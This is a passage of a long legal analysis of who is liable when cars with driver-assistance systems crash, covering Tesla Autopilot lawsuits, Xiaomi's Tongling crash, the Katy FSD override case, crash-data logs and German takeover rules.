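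The U.S. Constitution's guarantee of due process separately limits punitive damages by forbidding grossly excessive awards. Courts consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties the law provides for similar conduct.

- **Reprehensibility.** Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) points out that the jury blamed McGee most. But his larger share does not settle how badly Tesla behaved, because a company can act recklessly and still be the smaller cause of a crash.
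- **Ratio.** The award is 4.7 times Tesla's compensatory share but only about 1.6 times the total loss. The U.S. Supreme Court has suggested that when compensation is already substantial, a ratio of one to one may be the limit. Tesla accordingly asks for no more than $42.57 million.
- **Civil penalties.** Tesla compares the award with the federal maximum of $21,000 per vehicle, which makes it look more than 9,500 times too large. The Chamber also mentions the maximum for a related series of violations, $105 million. That seems a fairer comparison for a design shared by many cars, and the award is a little under twice as large.

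The possible results differ by almost $200 million, even if Tesla remains liable:

| Result of the appeal | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| One-to-one limit | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| One-to-one limit, with losses cut to $69 million as Tesla asked in 2025 | $22.8 million | $22.8 million | $45.5 million |
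| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |

Tesla refused a $60 million settlement offer, which the plaintiffs' lawyers disclosed in a court filing after the trial (Fortune, 2025). Assuming the jury's figures for the losses stand, refusing the offer will save Tesla money only if the appeal eliminates the punitive damages or cuts them below about $17 million. Even under the one-to-one limit on punitive damages, Tesla would pay $25 million more than the offer, before legal costs.

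The award could also affect other plaintiffs in Florida. Once a court has awarded punitive damages against a company over a design defect, Florida generally bars further punitive awards against it over the same defect in similar products. A later judge may allow another award only after finding clear and convincing evidence that the earlier one was too small, and must subtract the earlier amount from the new award. If the $200 million stands, Tesla could therefore use it to oppose punitive damages in other Florida cases about the same version of Autopilot. A large reduction would make it easier for the next plaintiff to argue that the earlier award was too small.

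### Florida's attorney general and the Senate bill

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also filed a brief on July 9, with the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia. The three states asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the net compensatory damages, the cap Tesla proposes. They argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. The federal judges need not accept Florida's view of its own statute, but they may give it more weight on the cap than a trade association's.

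Electrek reported that about three weeks earlier, Uthmeier's fundraising committee had accepted $25,000 from a political committee tied to the Southern Group, one of Tesla's lobbying firms in Florida. The firm has many clients, and Jason Garcia, who first reported the timing, cautioned that nothing established a link between the donation and Tesla.

Florida's legislature could change the rules for future crashes whatever the court decides. In January 2026, State Senator Tom Leek introduced a bill to shield the makers of driving systems from Level 2 upward. Under the text in Leek (2026), in *An act relating to liability of advanced driving system manufacturers and developers*, a manufacturer would not be liable for a system's design, warnings or performance unless the plaintiff proved one of four things by clear and convincing evidence:

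- a known manufacturing defect in the system's hardware caused the harm
- the system broke a federal safety standard for such systems
- the system was operating outside its operational design domain
- the manufacturer committed fraud or intentionally hid a known defect that put the plaintiff at unreasonable risk

The Benavides plaintiffs would have struggled to meet any of these conditions. They complained about Autopilot's design, not faulty hardware, and their case did not depend on a violation of a federal standard. Autopilot was running on a road where Tesla's manual advised against using it, but under the bill, operational design domains "do not apply" to Level 1 or 2 vehicles. That would have removed one of their main arguments and left them to prove fraud or concealment. Even then, the bill would have barred punitive damages if the design matched the state of the art when Tesla built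 the car.

The bill is not entirely consistent. One clause shields manufacturers from breach-of-warranty claims, and a later one says the bill does not limit those claims. In practice, though, a bystander could usually sue only the distracted driver, with whatever insurance that driver had.

The bill died in the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 13, 2026, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 1616* (2026). Electrek reported that Leek can file it again next session, and that state records show the Southern Group recently began lobbying for Tesla on liability for driver-assistance systems.

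## What the car was advertised to do: Mendoza v. Tesla and the disputes over names

Florida's failed bill would still have let plaintiffs sue for fraud, which concerns what a company said about a car rather than how it built the car. The Key Largo victims lost their misrepresentation claim because they had not relied on Tesla's statements themselves, but a Tesla owner can argue that he did. In 2025 a federal judge in California let such a claim over an owner's death go ahead, ruling that the name "Autopilot" was enough to support it.

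### The fire truck on Interstate 680

On February 18, 2023, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, 31, was driving his 2014 Model S on Interstate 680 in Contra Costa County, California, when it hit a fire truck at about 70 mph. The crash killed him and seriously injured his brother Caleb, in the passenger seat. Data from the wreck showed that Autopilot had come on about 12 minutes earlier, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) adds that the crash happened at about 4 a.m. and that the ladder truck was parked across the lane because its crew was dealing with an earlier accident.

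Like McGee's car, the Model S did not stop for a stationary vehicle across its path, and the plaintiffs alleged that the car was defective. They also sued over Tesla's advertising, which they said had led Mendoza to think the car "would drive itself and he no longer needed to drive it". Tesla denied fault, saying Mendoza had ignored warnings in the owner's manual and active warnings inside the car.

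### Judge Chhabria's order

Tesla asked for judgment on the pleadings, which would end claims before either side had presented evidence. In deciding such a request, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would then allow the claim. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore decided no facts in his order of May 16, 2025, *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc* (2025). He called the name "plausibly misleading". IT之家 overstated this by reporting that he had found it misleading.

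Chhabria let the misrepresentation claims continue. He thought they were more plausible because the complaint alleged that Tesla employees had worried about the name "Autopilot" and that German regulators had asked Tesla to change it. California law can bar a misrepresentation claim when a statement misleads only by what it leaves out. Chhabria held that this rule did not protect Tesla, because the plaintiffs said the name itself was misleading.

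The complaint also quoted two remarks Musk made in 2016, that autonomous driving was "basically a solved problem" and that Autopilot was "probably better" than a person at the wheel. Mendoza's car predated those remarks by two years, but Chhabria thought they could still mislead its owner because Tesla updates its cars' software remotely. He also let the plaintiffs challenge Musk's predictions. A prediction cannot normally support a fraud claim, but it can if the speaker claims special expertise and listeners may reasonably rely on it. Musk ran the company and had repeatedly told investors and the press that its cars would soon drive themselves.

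Those rulings helped the plaintiffs less than they seemed to, because the complaint did not identify any statement Mendoza had relied on except the name. Under a California rule from tobacco litigation, a person misled by a long advertising campaign does not have to identify particular advertisements if they all carried the same core message. Chhabria doubted that Musk's remarks shared one. In 2020, for example, Musk said Tesla's statistics showed that driving with Autopilot was safer than driving without it. That could be true even if his 2016 remark was false, since a system that drives poorly on its own might still help a human driver. The technology had also changed a great deal between the two remarks. To use any statement other than the name, the plaintiffs would need evidence that Mendoza himself had relied on it.

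The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, later drew a similar distinction in a case brought by Tesla investors. It rejected their claims in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025). The judges noted that Tesla had said its system needed a "fully attentive driver", and they read Musk as claiming only that a driver with the technology was safer than one without it. The decision is not precedent, and it concerned investors rather than drivers. Tesla could still use the same reading against an injured owner, who would have to show he took Musk to mean the car could drive without supervision.

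Chhabria dismissed the claim that Tesla had concealed Autopilot's limits. A company can be liable for concealment only if it had a duty to disclose, and telling a half-truth can create that duty. The complaint identified only one statement Mendoza had relied on, the name, and the plaintiffs had called it a lie to support their misrepresentation claim, so they could not use it as a half-truth to support the concealment claim. The dismissal did them little harm, because Chhabria let them amend the claim and questioned whether they needed it.

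Tesla settled the rest of the case on confidential terms before it reached a jury, as Lambert (2026) reported on September 2 in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*. Chhabria's ruling may have prompted the settlement, as IT之家 said, but Tesla settled more than 15 months after the ruling, and by then it had also lost the Benavides trial.

### From an advertisement to a crash

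To shift liability through a misrepresentation claim, a plaintiff usually has to show that the driver saw the carmaker's statement, believed it, relied on it while driving and was injured as a result.

Every owner of a car with Autopilot has seen the name. It is much harder to prove that a particular driver saw a particular remark by Musk, especially if the driver is dead and the evidence has to come from messages, browsing records or relatives. Hsu was alive to testify, and it emerged that she had seen very little of Tesla's marketing. Musk's fame does not prove that a driver saw his posts. In a separate lawsuit by Tesla buyers, the court record showed that two of his posts about a coast-to-coast autonomous drive drew only about 300 and 2,000 engagements, although his account has more than 200 million followers. Many more people may have seen the posts without reacting to them, but the buyers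 offered no evidence of how many.

Tesla's warnings matter most in deciding what the driver believed. An owner who has accepted a notice that he must be prepared to take over, and who then sees alerts to hold the wheel, will struggle to persuade jurors that he thought the car needed no driver. The Mendoza plaintiffs replied that the advertising had led Mendoza to think so, which was a difficult case to make. McGee believed only that Autopilot was a "copilot", which is easier to reconcile with the warnings. The federal judge in McGee's case also thought that on-screen messages with no mention of danger were instructions, not warnings.

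A buyer may rely on an advertisement when he pays for Autopilot, but the injury follows from a later decision to look away. By then he may trust the car because it has driven him to work without trouble for months. Musk made the 2016 remarks almost seven years before Mendoza's crash, so Tesla could have argued that experience had replaced advertising as the reason for any trust Mendoza placed in the car. The plaintiffs could have answered that the name encouraged him to start trusting it. A claim that the car's design made drivers complacent avoids this problem, because it does not matter whether the complacency came from advertising or experience.

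Finally, the plaintiff has to show that the driver would have been watching the road if not for the advertising. Drivers can be tired at 4 a.m. whatever they think of their car's software, and a car's log can show that nobody braked but not why.

A bystander has a further difficulty in suing over advertising that only the driver heard. Florida's law ended the misrepresentation claim in Benavides for that reason, but a California judge took a different view of a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a family's pickup truck and killed Jovani Maldonado, 15. Tesla argued that it had made no misrepresentation to his family. In March 2025 Judge Rebekah Evenson held that a jury could decide whether the Tesla's driver had relied on false claims by Tesla and Musk, according to *Tesla Faces Fraudulent Misrepresentation and Punitive Damages for First Time* by Singleton Schreiber, the law firm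 that represented the Mendoza plaintiffs. Field (2025), in *Tesla Faces Fraud Claims Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, reported that the judge also found the family had not sued too late. The claim for punitive damages survived as well. The possibility of punitive damages is a large part of the appeal of a fraud claim, because fraud is one of the grounds on which California allows them.

### Misled buyers and unsafe cars

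California's consumer-protection statutes remove some of these difficulties. Under their reasonable-consumer standard, a buyer must prove that a statement would probably mislead a reasonable buyer about something that matters to the purchase, but doesn't have to prove separately what was in his own mind. The consumer-expectations test for defects also relies on a hypothetical ordinary person, but it applies to the product rather than to statements about it.

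| | Reasonable-consumer standard | Consumer-expectations test |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A statement about the product | How safely the product performed |
| Failure | The statement would probably mislead a reasonable buyer | The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect |
| Usual claimant | A buyer | Anyone the product injured, including a bystander |
| Usual loss | Money spent on something worth less than promised | Injury or death |

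Misleading buyers and selling a defective car are separate wrongs, and a company can do either without the other. For example, a company that advertises a parking feature its cars lack has misled buyers even if the cars are perfectly safe. Advertising can matter to both claims because it helps form what ordinary consumers expect, but in a defect claim it is only evidence. The jury in Hsu heard that Tesla had overstated Autopilot's abilities and still found no defect.

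### The buyers' class action

The largest test of the reasonable-consumer standard against Tesla does not involve a crash. Thomas LoSavio paid $8,000 for two driver-assistance packages on a new Model S in early 2017. He says he relied on Tesla's claim that its cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves, and on Musk's promise of an autonomous drive from Los Angeles to New York, which has not taken place. In 2024 Musk said that Tesla would have to replace the computers of some buyers who had paid for Full Self-Driving.

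LoSavio wanted to represent other California buyers too. A court allows such a class action for damages only if the questions the buyers share outweigh those that differ between them. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed it in part in August 2025 (*In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, 2025). She let people who had bought the Full Self-Driving package between October 2016 and July 2024 sue as a class over the hardware statement, unless they were bound to take disputes to private arbitration. She excluded people who had bought only a cheaper package that did not promise full self-driving.

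The dispute was over how many buyers had seen the statement. Tesla does not run television commercials or sell through independent dealers, and the statement had been on the Autopilot page of its website for almost eight years. Lin inferred that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the Full Self-Driving package would have read the page. Tesla pointed out that in December 2019 more than 11 million people visited its site but only about 14,000 opened that page. Lin replied that most visitors were not there to buy the package, so the figures were weak evidence about those who were. She refused to make the same inference about the coast-to-coast drive, because Musk had mentioned it only four times and there was no evidence that the website had mentioned it.

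Tesla also argued that its manuals and contracts made it "crystal clear" that the technology was meant to assist the driver, not replace him. Lin rejected this because those documents described what the cars could do at the time, while the hardware statement concerned what they would be able to do later, and a buyer could believe both. That reasoning suits a buyer who wants his money back, but it would do little for an injured driver, because someone who believes that the car will drive itself after a future update has no reason to think it can do so yet. An injured driver needs a statement about what the car can already do, which is why the name and Musk's "probably better" remark mattered so much in Mendoza.

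On October 16, 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges threw out Lin's order, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They held that the plaintiffs could not show that every class member had been exposed to the hardware statement, and that what each buyer had seen raised too many individual questions. The ruling did not decide whether the statement was false, and LoSavio's lawsuit is still pending. His lawyers said the panel had not fully appreciated how important the statement was to Tesla's marketing. The buyers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard and save the class, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

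Lin's inference seems right for most buyers, since few people spend that much on a feature without reading the seller's description of it. But some will have bought after a test drive or on a friend's advice, and the panel would not assume they had seen the page. Without a class, most buyers will probably not pursue their claims, because a lawsuit costs far more than the package did. An injured driver's claim is usually large enough to bring alone, but it still requires proof that the driver saw the statement, which the class lacked for its members.

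### California's case against the names

In 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading the public with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a claim that the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The department did not have to prove that anyone had relied on Tesla's advertising or suffered an injury. Tesla argued in its defense that the department had known about the names since 2014 and 2016, according to Electrek (2026). After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge ruled against Tesla and described its naming as part of a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

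The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The department adopted the findings on December 16, 2025, but put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect (California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025)). Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Five weeks after the decision, it stopped including Autosteer in new cars. On February 17, 2026, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would not face a suspension (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)).

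The decision gives injured drivers no compensation, and a judge might not let a jury hear about it, because the department was deciding whether advertising broke a licensing law, not whether it caused a crash. If jurors did hear about it, the finding that Tesla had been deliberately ambiguous would support a claim for punitive damages. Tesla could answer that the regulator tolerated the names for years, so it can hardly have thought them an obvious danger.

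The change of names will probably matter more than the penalty. A driver who crashes while using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) will have a harder time than the Mendoza plaintiffs, because the name itself includes a warning to supervise. That driver will have to rely more on other statements by Tesla and Musk, and will need proof of having seen them.

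## Who was in control in the last seconds: the Tongling and Katy crashes

Jurors need to know what the driver and the software each did before they can decide what the driver should have done. Most of that evidence comes from the car's log, a timed record of its speed, pedals, steering and alerts, and whether the system was on. Near Tongling, in eastern China, a driver took control about a second after the car warned her but still hit a concrete barrier, according to the car's log. In Katy, Texas, the log of a Tesla whose driver blamed the software shows that the accelerator was pressed to the floor.

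### Two to four seconds near Tongling

Three women died when a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on the night of March 29, 2025. They were students travelling from Hubei province to Anhui, and one of them, surnamed Luo, was driving, according to an article from The Paper reposted by Wenxuecity (2025). The car was using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), which manages speed, lane changes and ramps on highways, according to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*. Roadworks had closed part of the highway and diverted traffic into the opposite lane, according to Jiemian.

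Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data. Shine listed the earlier alerts and Gizmochina (2025) the last few seconds:

| Time | Relative to the obstacle warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | 17 minutes before | NOA came on at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | 16 minutes before | Car gave a mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | 7 minutes 36 seconds before | Car told the driver to hold the steering wheel |
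| 22:44:24 | 0 | Car warned of an obstacle and began to slow |
| 22:44:25 | 1 second after | Driver took control, steering 22 degrees left and braking at 31 percent |
| 22:44:26 | 2 seconds after | Driver steered 1 degree right and braked at 38 percent |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | 2 to 4 seconds after | Car hit the barrier |

The last speed Xiaomi reported was 97 km/h, just before impact. Some accounts put the crash about two seconds after the warning, but the timeline allows up to four. That limit is approximate because the timeline gives only whole seconds.

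Whether Luo had two seconds or four affects how much braking could have slowed the car. At the average of the two recorded speeds, the car covered about 59 meters in two seconds and 118 meters in four. Hard braking at 0.7 g stops a car from 116 km/h in about 76 meters. If Luo had only two seconds, the car would have hit the barrier at about 54 km/h even if she had braked fully the moment the warning came. If she had four, and took 1.5 seconds to react before braking hard, it would have hit at about 32 km/h, a third of the last recorded speed.

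Luo took control quickly, which doesn't suggest that she was deeply distracted. The distraction alert had come 16 minutes earlier and the hands-on warning more than seven minutes earlier, so neither is good evidence of what she was doing when the obstacle appeared. She pressed the brake less than halfway. She may have been trying to steer around the obstacle, or she may not have understood how close the barrier was, and the log is consistent with either explanation.

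The published timeline also leaves out how long an attentive driver could have seen the roadworks. NOA is a Level 2 system, so watching for hazards was Luo's job. George McGee, the driver in the Key Largo crash, had a clear view of the intersection for 11 seconds. If Luo could see the roadworks for about that long, much of the fault was probably hers. If the closure came into view only when the car was three or four seconds away, the case against Xiaomi is much stronger, because its software had been driving toward the closure at 116 km/h.

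Xiaomi's emergency braking was not a backup either, because it did not respond to traffic cones, water-filled barriers, stones or animals, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *小米SU7事故后* (2025). Tesla also had not designed its collision-avoidance systems to detect the barrier in Walter Huang's fatal crash. A manufacturer can disclose such a limit in a manual, but drivers meet cones and barriers at roadworks, and an ordinary buyer might well expect a highway system to brake for them.

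### What the authorities did after Tongling

On April 3, 2025, the highway police in Tongling told The Paper that they were still investigating. No official finding of cause or court ruling appears to have become public since. Industry figures told Southern Metropolis Daily that the driver remains responsible at Level 2, but that Chinese rules did not make clear who is responsible when a driver does not respond in time to a car's request to take over. Luo did respond, so even a clear rule about ignored requests would not settle her case.

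Regulators acted on the cars sooner than on the question of blame. OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025) reports that they were finalizing stricter rules for driver assistance by July 2025. That September, Xiaomi recalled more than 116,000 SU7s over a safety risk in their driver assistance. OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025) links the recall to the Tongling crash and attributes the deaths to the system's failure to detect the hazard and give adequate warning. Software writes the summaries in the OECD's incident database, so they are no substitute for a police finding.

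The deaths may also have had a cause unrelated to the steering, as the car caught fire and its doors reportedly failed to open (Caixin Global, 2026). Chinese regulators began drafting rules on door handles after the crash (Bloomberg's *Xiaomi Driver Death Fuels China Push For New EV Door Design*, 2025). The rules they approved in January 2026 require every door to have a mechanical handle that works without power, with deadlines of 2027 for new models and 2029 for existing ones (VOI's *Results of Investigation of Xiaomi Car Fire in China*).

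A driver can therefore be at fault for a collision while the manufacturer is at fault for some of the injuries. That argument has already come up over another SU7, which crashed in Chengdu at 167 km/h in October 2025. An official accident liability statement held the driver, whom police suspected of being drunk, fully responsible. His family rejected the conclusion, and their lawyers argued that responsibility for the collision did not settle every question of liability. The Tongling families could make the same argument about the fire and the doors, even if police eventually blame Luo for the crash.

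### The accelerator in Katy

On June 19, 2026, at about 8:03 p.m., Michael Butler, 44, was driving a 2025 Tesla Model 3 along Rose Hollow Lane, a residential street in Katy with a 30 mph limit. The street ends at an intersection where traffic must turn right. The car went straight on, crossed a driveway and broke through the front wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. It was daylight and the road was dry.

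Butler, who was delivering food for DoorDash, told paramedics that the car was on "Autopilot" and told police that it was in Full Self-Driving mode. He said he had changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out", according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026).

According to court records, however, Butler had used FSD on several deliveries that day without trouble. He allegedly pressed the accelerator as the car approached a stop sign, and the car rolled through. It then signalled left and began to steer into the next turn, but he pressed the accelerator again and the wheel turned right (FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*). The pedal reached the floor within six seconds. The car was going 73 mph when it hit the curb and left the ground, and nobody had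 touched the brake in the previous minute.

The NTSB confirmed in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence*, its preliminary report of July 15, 2026, that Butler had engaged FSD (Supervised) and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

Prosecutors had already charged Butler with manslaughter on July 1. In Texas, manslaughter requires recklessness and carries two to 20 years in prison. In mid-July he was still in jail, with bond set at $150,000 and a hearing due on August 10, Covering Katy News reported.

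Avila's daughter and son-in-law, Jennifer and Justin Barbour, sued Tesla and Butler within days of the crash. They are seeking more than $1 million plus punitive damages (Stan, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*, 2026). They allege that the software failed to detect the end of the road and stop, and they also claim deceptive marketing, Transport Topics reported. The case, *Barbour v. Tesla*, is in Harris County District Court (Claims Journal, *Tesla Sued After Woman Killed by Car Crashing into Her House*, 2026).

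The NTSB's finding weakens that complaint, because software can hardly be blamed for failing to stop while the driver is pressing the accelerator all the way down, but it does not end the case. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* argued that drivers who find the software hesitant get used to keeping a foot on the accelerator while FSD steers. Butler's phone had searches such as "Tesla fsd too timid". On this view, Tesla designed a car that shares control in a way that invites mistakes. The family would still have to prove that this design caused a driver to hold the pedal down long enough to reach 73 mph, a much bigger mistake than hurrying the car through a stop sign.

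They could also propose an alternative design, such as software that refuses full acceleration toward a house on a 30 mph street. Tesla could answer that drivers sometimes need full power to escape danger, and that a car shouldn't override its driver based on a guess. That argument supports limiting the feature carefully, but is less convincing as a reason to leave it out where the road is about to end.

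### What a log can separate

A good log can usually distinguish a silent failure from a late takeover or an override:

| Event | What the log shows | Example | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent failure | System on, no alert, no response from the driver | Mountain View, 2018 | Why the driver did not act |
| Late takeover | An alert, then the driver steering or braking | Tongling | How long the hazard had been visible |
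| Override | Driver input while at least part of the system stays on | Katy | Whether the driver meant it |

Some crashes fit more than one row. At Key Largo, an override came first and a silent failure followed.

Recording only who was in control at the moment of impact would be misleading. Luo took over between one and three seconds before the Tongling car hit the barrier, so the car was under manual control at impact. A company could truthfully state that a human was driving, but that would leave out who had chosen the speed and path until the takeover.

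Descriptions of an override need the same care. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI software, wrote on X three days after the Katy crash that the driver "manually overrode self-driving", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Transport Topics reported this as a statement that the system wasn't engaged. The NTSB found, more precisely, that Butler had engaged FSD and then overridden it. The family has little to say about FSD's performance if it was off, but can at least ask what it was doing if it was on and still steering.

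The published records describe the steering wheel turning to the right as the car sped up, but they do not make clear whether Butler or the software turned it. If Butler did, he would have cancelled FSD and taken over the whole car, but if the software did, it was still choosing the path. A record of the force on the wheel might settle the question.

Investigators can check some claims without relying on the crashed car. After a fatal Tesla crash near Spring, Texas, in 2021, the NTSB tested a matching car on the same road and found that adaptive cruise control could be switched on there, but Autosteer was not available (NTSB, 2021).

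No log records a driver's reasons. At least three explanations fit the pedal data from Katy:

- **Butler wanted to go faster.** Prosecutors are using his searches as evidence that he overrode the speed on purpose. The searches help explain the press at the stop sign, but they are weaker evidence about the last six seconds, since impatience with slow software is not a reason to drive at a house.
- **He pressed the wrong pedal.** Electrek thought this the most likely explanation. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake will press harder as the car speeds up, so the log would show a pedal on the floor and an untouched brake.
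- **He lost consciousness.** Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). That makes a blackout less likely but does not exclude a faint. Elluswamy wrote that the accelerator stayed down even after the crash, which could suggest a man who had passed out or one who had panicked.

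Deliberate speeding could support the manslaughter charge. Pressing the wrong pedal by mistake is usually only negligence, which would not support it. A blackout that the driver could not have foreseen might clear him of both manslaughter and negligence. Cabin camera video could help distinguish these explanations, but the published accounts mention only dashcam footage, so it is unclear whether any cabin video exists.

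### Who holds the record

In practice, the manufacturer controls much of this evidence. American cars commonly have an event data recorder, or black box, which saves a few seconds of speed, pedal and seatbelt data around a crash. Under the federal Driver Privacy Act of 2015, that data belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent, a court order or another legal ground to retrieve it. But the black box need not record what the driver-assistance software detected or did. Detailed video and software data may be stored elsewhere in the car or on the company's servers, where the Act does not give the owner the same right.

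The Katy evidence became public in an order that favored Tesla. The company gave its account on social media before the family sued. Butler then let police download the car's data, and the NTSB, which included Tesla in its investigation, published its findings in July. The family's lawyers, Zehl & Associates, were still seeking the "collision snapshot data" when police arrested Butler, and said they wanted to reach their own conclusion. Tesla's account of the pedal was correct, but the family could not check it in June.

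The Key Largo plaintiffs had a much harder time. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025), which relies on Electrek's reading of the trial transcripts, gave this sequence:

- Within about three minutes of the crash, McGee's car sent Tesla a snapshot containing video, black-box data and signals from the car's internal network. The car then deleted its own copy.
- When a police investigator asked for data, a Tesla lawyer told him what to request in his letter. Tesla supplied call logs and a copy of the owner's manual, but not the snapshot.
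- Police took the car's computer to a Tesla service center, where technicians said its data was corrupted.
- Tesla told the plaintiffs that the snapshot did not exist. Forensic experts later found traces on the computer showing that the car had created and uploaded it, and Tesla then acknowledged having it.

Techdirt, which is hostile to Tesla, called the company's conduct a cover-up. Judge Bloom found no bad faith before the trial but later sanctioned Tesla, and the two decisions are hard to reconcile on the company's motives. Whatever Tesla's motives were, the injured people needed an expert who could prove that a file had once existed, and few people with smaller claims could afford one.

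The recovered snapshot did not settle whether McGee's hands were on the wheel. The plaintiffs' lawyer told the jury that it showed his hands off the wheel, while Tesla had argued before trial that the car detected his hands during the last 20 seconds. The car inferred this from its torque sensor, whose reading can conflict with other evidence.

A person hurt in such a crash should therefore write to the manufacturer as early as possible, asking it to preserve the video and software records as well as the black box data. In American federal courts, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records. If it loses them for good, the judge can order a remedy, but can tell jurors to presume the lost records were unfavorable to that party only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. Intent is hard to prove against a company that can blame a routine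 deletion.

Xiaomi also controlled what the public knew about the Tongling crash. It sent staff to help police recover the data and published only part of it. The driver died, and the registered owner, whom the company reached within 20 seconds of the impact, was someone else (Carscoops). Experts told Southern Metropolis Daily that manufacturers should have to upload takeover times and emergency-braking records immediately to an independent custodian. This would stop a company from choosing what to release after a crash, but the rule would also need to list what a car must log, because a company could still record too little.

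### The 30-second rule

The United States has a more limited requirement. Since 2021, NHTSA has ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes in which an automated system of Level 2 or higher was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Under a June 2025 amendment, manufacturers must report crashes of Level 2 cars only if they involve a death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user, and they have five days to do so.

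The window requires companies to include crashes even if the system switched itself off just before impact, as at Key Largo, or the driver took over, as Luo did near Tongling. It also covers crashes like the one in Katy, even though the driver there was pressing the accelerator.

A crash report is not evidence that the software caused the crash, so a plaintiff who cites the total number of reports as a count of software failures is misusing it. The total also depends on which crashes manufacturers learn about. A company whose cars send it data after every serious impact will report crashes that another company would never hear about, which can make the better-informed company look more dangerous.

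NHTSA looks more closely at a small number of cases. In the past decade, it has opened 46 special investigations of crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, including the Katy crash, and people died in more than a dozen of those crashes, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Like the NTSB's investigations, these can establish what the car did but not how to divide the blame.

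## German and British law on the driver who is asked to take over

George McGee, Walter Huang and the driver in the Tongling crash all had a duty to watch the road. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may look away until the car issues a takeover request, so a court has to decide how soon that person should have responded. American judges would have to decide this under general negligence law. Germany enacted a rule for it in 2017, and Britain did so in 2024.

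### What a German driver may do

The German rules are in the Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909). They apply to cars with an "automated driving function", which in practice means Level 3. Older accounts use "highly or fully automated", but the Act now uses the shorter term after the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, passed an amendment in March 2026 (the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026)).

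A driver who has switched on such a function may turn away from the traffic and the controls, but must stay receptive enough to take over at any time. When the system requests it, the driver must resume control *unverzüglich* (without undue delay). The driver must do the same without a request on noticing that the conditions for using the function no longer exist, or when this is so obvious that the driver ought to notice.

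The duty to act without a request is modest. If the system works only in dry weather and heavy rain drums on the roof, a driver reading a book would notice and would have to look up. A court could hardly expect the same driver to notice the car drifting slightly within its lane, because then nobody could safely use the permission to look away. A driver who falls asleep is no longer receptive and has broken the rule even if nothing goes wrong.

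The person who switches the function on is still the driver in law while the software steers, even though the Act lets them look away. Being the driver rather than a passenger affects both what they may have to pay and what they can claim.

The Act does not specify how many seconds the driver has to take over. A paper from the Deutscher Bundestag defines *unverzüglich* as without culpable hesitation and leaves the answer to the facts of each case. The car must give the request with a "sufficient" reserve of time, which is equally vague. The German consumer federation (vzbv) objected to this before the law passed, in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2016). It also wanted carmakers to enforce proper use by technical means, much as the Key Largo plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autosteer on unsuitable roads. The Act requires only that the system point out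 improper use.

The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, complained that the bill shifted the remaining risks heavily onto the driver, according to a document published by the Deutscher Bundestag. The complaint has some force because the Act gives courts no figure for judging whether a warning came too late or a driver reacted too slowly. If a crash happens a few seconds after a request to take over, the driver can argue that the warning was late and the manufacturer can argue that the driver was slow.

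### Who pays in Germany

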